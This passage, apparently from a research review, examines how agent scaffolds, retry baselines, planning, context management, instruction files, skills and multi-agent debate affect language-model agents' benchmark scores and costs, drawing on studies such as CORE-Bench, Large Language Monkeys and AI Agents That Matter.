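GPT-4 did better with plugins, which were add-ons for browsing, reading files and calculating, and answered about 68 questions. However, Mialon and colleagues chose the plugins for each question themselves, guessing which ones it would need, and they describe the score as an "oracle" estimate that nobody could easily reproduce. AutoGPT had to choose its tools automatically, and its tools were different. The researchers suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and settings were partly responsible for its poor results and called for a new evaluation.

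### The same scaffold with a few hints

Researchers still used AutoGPT as a baseline in 2024. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of published research from the original code and data. It has three tasks for each of 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. In the easy version, the agent gets the code's output and only has to find the right figures in it. In the medium version, it also has to run the code, with a file that sets up the necessary software. In the hard version, it gets only the authors' instructions, so it must install the software and work out which command to run. A task counts as solved only if the agent answers every question about the paper correctly.

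All the papers came from CodeOcean, a site for research code that runs with little effort. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that this biases the benchmark towards work that is already reproducible. Ordinary papers would probably be harder to reproduce.

Siegel and colleagues ran AutoGPT almost unchanged, adding mainly a tool for asking questions about images. They then spent a few days adapting it to the benchmark and called the result CORE-Agent. They added a check that the agent had submitted its report file with the right headings. Most of the other changes were hints in the prompt, such as which program extracts text from a PDF, or an instruction to work out what software the code needs before running it. They wrote the hints after reading logs of failures on 45 of the papers, and tested both agents on the other 45.

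| Scaffold and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |

These results give considerable support to people who worry about later scaffolding. A few days' work tripled GPT-4o's score on the hard tasks, and the small, cheap model with hints beat the large one without them. An evaluator who had tried only AutoGPT would have badly underestimated both models. The absolute numbers are small (6.7% is three papers out of 45, and 21.5% is between nine and ten), and Siegel and colleagues ran AutoGPT only once. But CORE-Agent scored higher in all six comparisons. Changing the scaffold also changed the score of a much later model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on this benchmark.

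A sceptic can reply that CORE-Agent's changes did not make the scaffold more elaborate in the relevant sense. AutoGPT already had planning, self-criticism and memory, and it reproduced three papers with them. The improvement came from a format check and some practical advice about one kind of work. Some of it may have come from getting reports filed properly where AutoGPT had failed to do so, and there is no reason to expect advice about PDFs to help an agent with other jobs. Siegel and colleagues expected stronger models to need fewer such adjustments. GPT-4o did gain less than GPT-4o mini on the easy and medium tasks, but the two gained about the same on the hard tasks.

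The remaining failures resembled those AutoGPT users saw in 2023, with agents getting stuck installing the same software over and over. Increasing the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task raised GPT-4o's score only from 26% to 31% on the papers used for development. Successful attempts cost $0.54 on average and failed ones $2.59, so agents that succeeded usually did so early.

### A weak model or a weak scaffold

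AutoGPT collected 100,000 GitHub stars in about three weeks, but it then answered fewer than 5% of GAIA's questions correctly. Stars and demonstrations were fairly clearly no guide to how often it would complete a task. Both the people who thought it was about to replace programmers and those who saw a danger in ChaosGPT were relying on a few striking runs that somebody had chosen to post.

These studies don't show that elaborate scaffolds are useless, because none of them ran GPT-4 in a simple loop with AutoGPT's tools on the same questions. Yang and colleagues raised the score by as much as 41 points by changing the model and keeping the same loop. Siegel and colleagues kept the model and gained 14 to 36 points by adjusting the scaffold. Both the model and the scaffold mattered, but we can't tell how much of the failure in 2023 was due to each.

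Significant Gravitas raised $12 million in October 2023 and turned AutoGPT from a terminal program into a platform for building agents. In *AutoGPT Got 100K Stars and Then What?* (2026), an anonymous blogger counted 183,000 stars in April 2026 and wrote that the program people had starred no longer existed.

The basic loop did much better with later models. In their study of time horizons, Kwa and colleagues ran most models in a loop plainer than AutoGPT's, and newer models still completed increasingly long tasks. On GAIA, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 in a general-purpose scaffold, at about $4 per question. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini reached 58.2% in the same scaffold for about 44 cents per question. These figures cover only the 165 public questions, and the tools and scaffold had changed along with the models, so they can't show how AutoGPT would have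 done with a better model. They do show that language models could work as agents within two years, so it was wrong to conclude from AutoGPT's loops that they never would.

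## Retry baselines: why they work and how complex agents compare

None of the researchers who tested AutoGPT compared it with the simplest alternative, calling the same model again whenever an answer fails a test. In 2024, a Princeton group compared this approach with three better-regarded coding agents and found that a few lines of retry code did about as well as the best of them. But the tasks were short exercises, most of which GPT-4 could solve on the first attempt. How far the result applies to other work depends on when retrying helps, much of which can be explained with simple arithmetic.

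### Success after several attempts

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. With a perfect test to recognise correct answers, a retry baseline therefore succeeds at the pass@k rate introduced earlier:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.4, five attempts succeed 92% of the time.

This holds for a single task, but not when p is an average over a whole benchmark. Suppose a model solves half the tasks 80% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is also 40%, but five attempts raise its score only to about 50%, because retrying solves almost all of the easy half and none of the hard half.

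The uneven benchmark also costs more because it requires more attempts. A retry baseline stops at the first answer that passes, so it makes an average of (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p attempts at a task. If every task has p = 0.4, the average is about 2.3. On the uneven benchmark, the baseline averages 1.25 attempts at each easy task and makes all five at each impossible one. The overall average is about 3.1, and 80% of the attempts go to tasks the model can't solve. Similarly, CORE-Agent's failed attempts cost almost five times as much as its successful ones.

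Real benchmarks fall in between. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Based on its measured success rate on each problem, the expected share is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Even so, 61% is more than double its score from one attempt.

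*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger numbers of attempts. It gave the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench's repository repairs. Each attempt was a full run of the Moatless Tools scaffold. Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% with one attempt.

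Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total. In the same scaffold, one attempt per problem solved 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% for $39 with GPT-4o. Retrying the cheaper model therefore solved more problems for less money than a single attempt with either expensive model. The problems clearly varied in difficulty, since five DeepSeek attempts would have solved about 58% of them if all had been equally hard.

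These comparisons favor retrying because Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to check whether any attempt had worked. A programmer with a new bug report has no such tests, and the system that scored 43% had to commit to one patch per problem. So 56% is what DeepSeek's model could achieve if something reliably picked out its correct patches. The tests were also unreliable for 11.3% of the problems, where the same patch could pass on one run and fail on another, although Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing those problems.

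Retrying also helps only when a model has some chance of success on each attempt. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia, an older family of open models, solved none with 10,000 attempts.

### When wrong answers pass the test

Most software tests check only some of the ways a program can fail, so wrong answers can pass. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and all of its correct answers and a tenth of its wrong ones pass the test. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of producing a correct answer that passes and an 8% chance (0.8 × 0.1) of producing a wrong answer that passes. The other 72% of attempts fail the test, and the model tries again. Of the answers that pass, 0.20 / 0.28, or 71%, are correct, so the retry baseline can't be more than 71% accurate, however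 many attempts it makes.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing passed | Correct with a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 20% |
| 5 | 58% | 23% | 19% | 67% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 4% | 89% |
| No limit | 71% | 29% | 0% | 100% |

Iyengar proves the general version. If a correct answer passes with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the limit is

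tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Rejecting correct answers therefore lowers the limit too. If the test in the example also rejected half of the correct answers, the limit would fall from 71% to 56%.

Uneven task difficulty makes this worse. If the model can't solve a task at all, any answer that passes is wrong, and ten attempts with the same weak test have a 65% chance of producing one. Easy tasks end after an attempt or two, so later attempts go increasingly to tasks where a passing answer is probably wrong.

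Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval, the short programming problems on which LATS did so well. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from most of their models and used HumanEval's ordinary tests to accept or reject each one. They then ran the accepted programs through HumanEval+, which has many more tests. One accepted program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

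Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For many models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so they could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of retries. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on MBPP, another set of simple programming problems.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered the damage a wrong program can do. They assigned a value of 1 to a correct program and a penalty of up to 8 to a wrong program that passed the tests, and they ignored the cost of running the model. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. With a large enough penalty, it was better not to use the model at all. With a low penalty, the best number was much higher for some models, and the researchers could not explain why the models differed so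 much.

Iyengar used the same programs to measure a different quantity, the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the ordinary tests. This share rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The result is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often. A strong model's mistakes are presumably subtler and pass the tests more easily, but it makes so few that most of its accepted programs are still correct. A test suite that caught nearly all of an old model's mistakes may therefore miss many of a new one's.

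### Three elaborate agents on HumanEval

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al.) compares elaborate agents with simple retrying. It covers LATS, Reflexion and LDB, the agents that had both high reported scores on HumanEval and publicly available code. Reflexion has the model write down why its program failed before it tries again. LDB runs a failing program step by step to help a model find the fault. All three agents run the program on the example tests in the problem description and respond to failures. A separate set of tests determines the final score.

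Kapoor and colleagues wrote three baselines that use the same example tests. "Retry" calls the model up to five times and stops when a program passes. It keeps the temperature, which controls randomness, at zero and relies on the small variations that remain between calls. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature in steps to 0.5, so that later programs differ more from the ones that failed. "Escalation" starts with the small Llama-3 8B and moves on to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and then GPT-4 if the programs keep failing the tests.

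They ran each agent five times on all 164 problems. The table shows each agent's average score with GPT-4 and, in brackets, its lowest and highest. The last two columns come from a repeat with OpenAI's June 2023 version of the model.

| Method | Accuracy, April 2024 GPT-4 | Total cost | Accuracy, June 2023 GPT-4 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 | 86.5% | $2.94 |
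| Retry | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Warming | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 | 90.6% | $3.88 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 | 80.2% | $8.29 |
| LDB | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 | 91.2% | $9.31 |
| LATS | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 | 83.5% | $360.02 |

LDB tied with warming but cost 2.6 times as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone. Each solved problem cost about 1.6 cents with warming, 4 cents with LDB and 93 cents with LATS. Reflexion also scored below GPT-4 alone. With the newer GPT-4, Reflexion's runs overlapped with those of the model alone, but with the older one, Reflexion's best run was worse than the model's worst. LATS and Reflexion also have the model write its own extra tests. A mistaken test could have led them to reject good programs, though Kapoor and colleagues didn't check this.

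Kapoor and colleagues ran the older models because HumanEval's problems were more likely to be in the newer models' training data. The ranking of the methods hardly changed. Some LATS runs took more than two hours on a single problem, and the researchers had to stop one GPT-3.5 run after five hours and count it as a failure.

To compare cost and accuracy, they drew a frontier through the agents that no other agent beat on both. The frontier includes mixtures of agents, because anyone can send some problems to one agent and the rest to another. Escalation scored 85% for 27 cents. Sending about three-quarters of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would score about 91% for $1.93. That is more accurate than GPT-4 alone at the same cost, so GPT-4 alone isn't on the frontier. A cheaper form of LDB, which writes programs with GPT-4 and debugs them with GPT-3.5, did better than the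 one in the table. It scored 91% for $2.19, close to plain retrying on both measures. LDB's inventors had tested the cheaper form but not the more expensive one.

HumanEval left scaffolds little room to improve on GPT-4, which failed only about 17 of the 164 problems on its own. No scaffold could have added much more than ten points, and even warming solved only six more problems than GPT-4 alone. GPT-3.5 had more room to improve, and its score rose from 73.9% alone to 80.2% with LDB and 80.4% with LATS. Kapoor and colleagues don't report a retry baseline that uses only GPT-3.5, so it is unclear how much of that gain retrying alone would have given. Escalation scored higher than both scaffolds and cost less than half as much as LDB, but it could use GPT-4 when the cheaper models failed.

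Escalation's 85% is also lower than GPT-4's score alone, even though escalation could fall back on GPT-4. Escalation stopped once a program passed the examples, and programs from the cheap models sometimes passed those but failed the final tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, three of the paper's authors, later studied this weakness. They wrote that their results weakened the case for resampling to improve accuracy, and cited *AI Agents That Matter* as one of the papers that had made that case.

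Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning, reflection and debugging help with writing code, and thought they might be useful on harder tasks such as those in SWE-bench. Their paper also reports findings on agents that overfit their benchmarks, which is a separate problem. Their cost comparison is convincing for HumanEval, where a handful of GPT-4 calls could match LATS's result for much less money.

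### Harder programming tasks

Retrying is harder on SWE-bench because an agent sees the bug report and the code but not the tests that decide its score. The project's existing tests can show that a patch has broken something, but they usually passed before the patch too, so passing them doesn't show that the bug is fixed. Retrying therefore requires another way to choose among patches.

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting it decide what to do next. The model finds the relevant code, writes many candidate patches and writes a test meant to reproduce the bug. The program then chooses a patch using that test, the project's existing tests and a majority vote. Agentless solved 32% of SWE-bench Lite at about 70 cents per problem, the best result among open-source systems at the time. This suggests that letting the model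 control its own loop added little in 2024. But Agentless has more stages than a simple loop, and its designers planned them carefully, so its result also shows that a well-designed scaffold can beat the alternatives.

A model can also use a second attempt for self-repair. It reads its failed program and the error message, explains what went wrong and writes a corrected version, whereas a fresh sample starts again from the problem description. Repair is worthwhile if it succeeds more often than a fresh attempt with the same compute budget. It may not, because the model can misdiagnose its mistake or keep using a bad approach. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama on problems from HumanEval and a harder benchmark called APPS. After accounting for the compute repair used, the gains were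 often small and sometimes absent. They grew when a stronger model explained the mistake, and human explanations helped GPT-4 too. Poor diagnosis seems to have been the main problem, so newer models may do better.

Checking patches with a model can lower the score when an agent gets only one attempt. Iyengar analysed public runs of an agent on SWE-bench Verified and another model's estimates of whether each patch was correct. With one patch per problem, the agent solved 32.5%. Submitting only patches that the second model rated at least 50% likely to be correct reduced this to 25.1%, because the filter discarded good patches and there were no others to submit. With two attempts, a lenient filter was the better choice, and a stricter one became worthwhile from four attempts.

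Trying different agents doesn't fully solve the problem of uneven difficulty either. Across the 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined, 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified were never solved, and 67, including those 26, were each solved by fewer than 5% of the systems. Some of these problems may be faulty rather than hard, but the systems tended to fail on the same ones even though they had different scaffolds and often different models.

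More evaluators now publish costs. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports them beside accuracy, and its GAIA figures work out to about $6 per correct answer for Claude Opus 4 and $0.76 for o4-mini in the same scaffold. That comparison is between models, so it can't replace a retry baseline for judging a scaffold.

### Evolving programs and plain sampling

More recent evidence comes from code evolution, in which a system repeatedly has a model modify or combine earlier programs and keeps the promising ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this method to improve several mathematical bounds. These systems can contain thousands of lines of code, with rules for choosing which programs to develop, keeping them varied and switching between models. An automated scorer can usually measure the results exactly, so weak tests don't distort the comparison with plain sampling as they do on HumanEval.

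Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared code evolution systems with two simple baselines at equal budgets. Independent sampling asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling works in rounds, each time showing the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully in the previous round, without favouring the better ones. The main system they tested against was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, where Risi works and Gideoni had been an intern, so they had no obvious reason to want it to lose.

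| Kind of task | Equal budget | Elaborate system | Independent sampling at least as good | Sequential sampling at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours per competition | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Heuristics for optimisation problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

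The elaborate systems gained little from their extra complexity, but some organisation of the attempts was useful. Independent sampling lost to AIDE, an agent built for machine-learning competitions, in eight of ten competitions. Sequential sampling, which took only one file of code, did better than independent sampling because the model could build on earlier work.

The mathematical results are close, and Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems, probably with a much smaller budget. It was far behind on one, the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, where the goal is to find how many equal spheres can touch another of the same size. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, sequential sampling 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. Gideoni and colleagues don't know how much AlphaEvolve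 spent or how much expert knowledge its prompts contained, and either could explain the gap.

Expert knowledge made a large difference where Gideoni and colleagues could test it. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains several hints about good arrangements. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. The hints in CORE-Agent's prompt had a similar effect. The formulation of the problem also mattered more than the search. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that a search could cover more functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 on the same budget.

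Gideoni and colleagues also used these methods to design scaffolds automatically. Each method proposed scaffolds for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to use on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and picked the one that scored best on the 2024 problems. The chosen scaffolds scored more than ten points lower on the 2025 problems and did worse than a simple majority vote over several answers, which dropped about five points. The test sets used to choose scaffolds were so small that luck largely decided which one scored best. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the leading candidates more thoroughly before choosing, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

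### Tasks that supply no test

A retry baseline needs a way to recognise success, and many ordinary tasks don't have one. There is no test suite for a market report, for example, and Stroebl and colleagues point out that even programmers rarely have human-written tests before the code exists. Model-written tests may be worse than the tests Stroebl and colleagues used, because they can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

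Without a test, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappears. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 attempts at each MATH problem and chose an answer by majority vote or with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. But accuracy with the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The correct answer was often too rare to win a vote, and the reward model failed to identify it.

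Asking several models to judge the answers helps only on some tasks. In Iyengar's analysis of eight model judges, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six judges. The judges' mistakes were so similar that taking the majority of nine judgements instead of relying on one made almost no difference. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority vote added 1.2 points with four candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64.

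The retry studies are therefore weaker evidence against elaborate scaffolds on tasks that have no test. Retrying is not a strong baseline there, and a scaffold that finds better information or asks a better question might help much more. For example, in the same paper as their HumanEval comparison, Kapoor and colleagues built agents that search Wikipedia for the documents needed to answer questions from HotpotQA. With bare instructions, Llama-3-70B found all the right documents 45% of the time. Adding formatting instructions and up to eight worked examples raised this to 62% but more than tripled the running cost. A search for shorter prompts then cut that cost by about 40% with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the examples came from the same benchmark as the questions, and a better prompt is a modest addition compared with planners and critics.

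Elaborate scaffolds also need a test. LATS, Reflexion and LDB all relied on the example tests in the HumanEval problems. Without those tests, a critic has to judge the work by reading it, and so does a multi-agent debate, in which several model calls argue over an answer. If those calls miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer, more discussion may only make a wrong answer look better supported.

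In some dangerous tasks, an attacker can check whether an attempt worked and easily try again if it didn't. For example, they can test a buffer overflow exploit on a copy of the target program. Project Naptime needed several attempts to reach its perfect score on buffer overflows. An evaluator who allows only one attempt at such a task will underestimate what the model can do, even if scaffolds never improve.

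## Tests of single components and of multi-agent designs

LATS performed worse than a few lines of retry code, but that result doesn't show which part of LATS was at fault. An ablation is better suited to finding out, because the experimenter adds or removes only one part of a scaffold, keeps the model and tasks fixed, and measures how the success rate changes.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, ran ablations inside one lightweight scaffold, a simple loop to which they could add a written plan, special-purpose tools and several methods of keeping the history short. They used four models with public weights: Nvidia's Nemotron-3 at 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5 at 128 billion. The tasks were the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. In total, they tested 176 combinations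 of model, benchmark and settings.

### Plans and tools for weaker models

To test planning, Fan and colleagues told the model to write a plan before acting and gave it a tool for updating the plan. The scaffold added the current plan to every later prompt. Without the written plan, the model could still reason about what to do next, so the experiment measures the effect of a persistent written plan, not of planning in general. To test the tools, they removed those for reading, searching and editing files and left the model with a plain command line. The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Verified, with the average cost per task in brackets.

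| Model | Plan and tools | Tools, no plan | Plan, command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 13.6% ($0.02) | 10.2% ($0.03) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 46.6% ($0.25) | 42.4% ($0.35) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 67.8% ($3.31) | 69.4% ($1.11) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 69.0% ($4.65) | 45.4% ($1.72) |

The plan nearly doubled the smallest model's success rate. Without it, that model ended 69% of its runs before changing any code, usually while still looking for the right place to edit. With the plan, this fell to 28%. The two strongest models did slightly worse with a plan but cost about 30% less, largely because they took fewer steps to recheck patches they had already written.

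Fan and colleagues conclude that planning raises accuracy for weaker models and saves money for stronger ones. The evidence supports the cost claim fairly well, although the 550B model saved only about 4% on Terminal-Bench. The accuracy claim depends on the smallest model alone, and its gain on Terminal-Bench was only four tasks out of 89, which was not statistically significant. The 120B model is also much weaker than the top two, but planning didn't raise its success rate on either benchmark.

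The plan also made the smallest model's runs about four times as expensive. For the same money, the model could have made roughly four attempts at each task without a plan. Fan and colleagues didn't test this alternative, which would have needed a way to pick the correct patch.

The special-purpose tools helped the smallest model even more than the plan did. With only a command line, it kept calling tools that the scaffold no longer offered, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs ended that way. The largest Nemotron did better without the tools, at less than half the cost on SWE-bench Verified, because it could combine several operations in one command. Mistral's model scored about as well as the largest Nemotron when both had the tools. Without them it lost 23 points, though it gained 7 on Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens on the command line anyway. Whether a model needs special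 tools therefore depends on the type of task and how the model tends to use a particular interface, as well as on its general ability.

With stronger commercial models, the choice of tools made little difference to success. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) replaced the normal tools of Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, with a single tool that ran Python and shell code. They tested both agents on 93 computation tasks and 100 repairs from SWE-bench, with three runs of each. Success rates stayed within three points of those achieved with the cheapest alternative set of tools, and none of the differences was significant.

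The restriction cut Claude Code's costs by 25% on the computation tasks and Codex's by 20% on the repairs. Claude Code's repairs cost 14% more, but this difference was also not significant, and most of the increase came from tasks that at least some runs failed. These results support the sceptics, since removing most of a product's tools hardly changed what it could do. However, every version could still run code, so none was a model without tools.

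### Context management when the window is short

An agent's history of commands and outputs can outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Fan and colleagues' simplest scaffold ended the run with an error when this happened. They compared it with four ways of managing the history. One replaced old tool outputs with short stubs. Another also stored the original outputs so that the model could retrieve them. A third had the model summarise older messages. The last combined all these methods, using stubs first and summaries only if the history was still too long.

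The benefit shrank as the context window grew. Managing the history raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 36 points with 32,000 tokens, 16 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. Without management, 79% of runs overflowed the smallest window, and most ended while the model was still looking for the relevant code. Most of the gain therefore came from preventing runs from ending early. In the smallest window, the largest Nemotron solved 6.4% of the tasks without management and 55.6% with the combined method. Its cost per task rose from $0.26 to $1.45 because its runs lasted longer, but its cost per solved task fell from about $4.10 to $2.60.

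The more elaborate methods hardly improved on this. All four had similar success rates, although the combined method was usually the cheapest. Giving the model the option to recover its old outputs made no difference on average, and the stronger models almost never used it.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar pattern with different models. In her control condition, the scaffold kept the whole conversation and stopped when the conversation filled the context window. In the other condition, once the prompt reached half the window, the scaffold kept the four newest tool outputs in full and cut longer old ones to their beginning and end. With a window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completely solved 72 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 43 in the control condition. The same settings helped three other models, one of which went from 22 solved tasks to 53.

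With a window of 262,144 tokens, the advantage disappeared, and Qwen3.6 solved 102 tasks in the control condition and 101 with Lewis's package. Shortening the outputs had therefore recovered about half of the loss from using the small window, but it did not improve the model's results when the window was large enough. Besides managing context, the package detected repeated failures and other signs of a stalled run, prompted the model to try something else, and corrected a few predictable command problems. Lewis did not test these parts separately.

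The improvement in the small window also came with higher token use. Runs with the package used 80.7 million prompt tokens, about twice the control runs' 37.8 million, mostly because they continued after the control runs had stopped. They used about 1.1 million tokens per solved task, compared with 0.9 million for the control runs.

In both studies, the measured gain reflects a poor baseline as much as a good scaffold. Ending a run when the context window fills underestimates the model, and almost any method of shortening the history will fix most of the problem. Wider windows reduce the problem but may not remove it. The largest Nemotron still gained about 6 points from managing the history in a 128,000-token window, and a job that takes days would produce far more text than these repair tasks.

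### Instruction files and skills

Other additions give the agent knowledge instead of changing how it works. Many software projects now include an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md, that describes the code and lists the commands and conventions agents should use. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four combinations of coding agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. It used 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new ones from 12 less popular projects whose developers had added instruction files.

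Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the SWE-bench tasks and 2 points on the new ones, but neither difference was significant. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points, which was also not significant, but they did significantly better than the model-written files. The model-written files increased cost by 20% to 23%.

The agents mostly followed the instructions. For example, they used uv, a package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, but they didn't find the relevant code any sooner. The experiment graded only whether the patch passed its tests, so a file that makes an agent follow a project's style could be useful to the project's developers without raising the score.

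A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of work, sometimes with scripts or examples, which an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills prepared by people on 87 tasks in fields from finance to natural science. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 29 points, and was only about 12 points in software engineering, presumably because the models already knew that field better.

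That average is probably too high for ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which results did not measurably differ between their test conditions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the subject, reports that 16 of 84 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark went worse with skills. Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before starting work, which lowered success by 8 to 12 points, partly because the skills contained mistakes stated with confidence and partly because writing them took effort away from the task.

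Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, objected that SkillsBench's skills fit its tasks too closely. For a task about counting flood days at river stations, the skills named the data source and included code for detecting floods. Liu and colleagues collected 34,000 public skills and made the conditions gradually more realistic. With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, they got these results on 84 of the tasks:

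| Skills available to the agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Prepared skills, with an order to read them all | 55.4% |
| Prepared skills, to read or ignore | 51.2% |
| Prepared skills mixed with similar ones | 43.5% |
| Whatever the agent finds in the collection, with the prepared skills included | 40.1% |
| Whatever it finds, with the prepared skills removed | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Most of the 20-point gain disappeared when the agent had to find a suitable skill itself. In the last search condition, two weaker models did slightly worse than with no skills, perhaps because they followed irrelevant advice. Letting the agent both search for skills and rewrite them for the task recovered some of the benefit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%, though it also gave the model extra work time on each task.

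Skills can also save money without raising success. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, wrote seven general rules, such as reusing a script instead of writing a similar one. The rules reduced cost by 8% to 42% in six of eight settings and left success rates about the same. Hu and colleagues also gave the agents a tool for searching a map of how the parts of the code depend on each other. The tool raised cost by 8% to 28% in four settings, partly because it returned so much text, and rarely affected success.

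The results for prepared skills partly support concerns about gains after a model's release. Anyone can write a skill for an existing model, and prepared skills raised success on SkillsBench's seven cybersecurity tasks by 19 points. But the writer has to know something the model doesn't, and agents that wrote their own skills did worse. As with the hints in CORE-Agent's prompt, the gain comes more from expert knowledge than from an elaborate scaffold.

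### Several agents against one

A fair test of a multi-agent design compares it with a single agent given the same budget. The simplest way for the single agent to use that budget is to answer the question repeatedly and take the majority answer, a method called self-consistency. In a debate, several copies of the model answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own, often for more than one round. An orchestrator divides a job among sub-agents and combines their results.

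Voting is the natural baseline for debate because it uses repeated answers without discussion. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Debate did better than a single answer, but when each method used nine responses per problem, debate scored about 83% and voting about 88%. A model in a debate can abandon a right answer after seeing a wrong one, whereas voting keeps the attempts independent. The test used an old model and problems with short answers, and voting is much harder to apply to a report or a patch.

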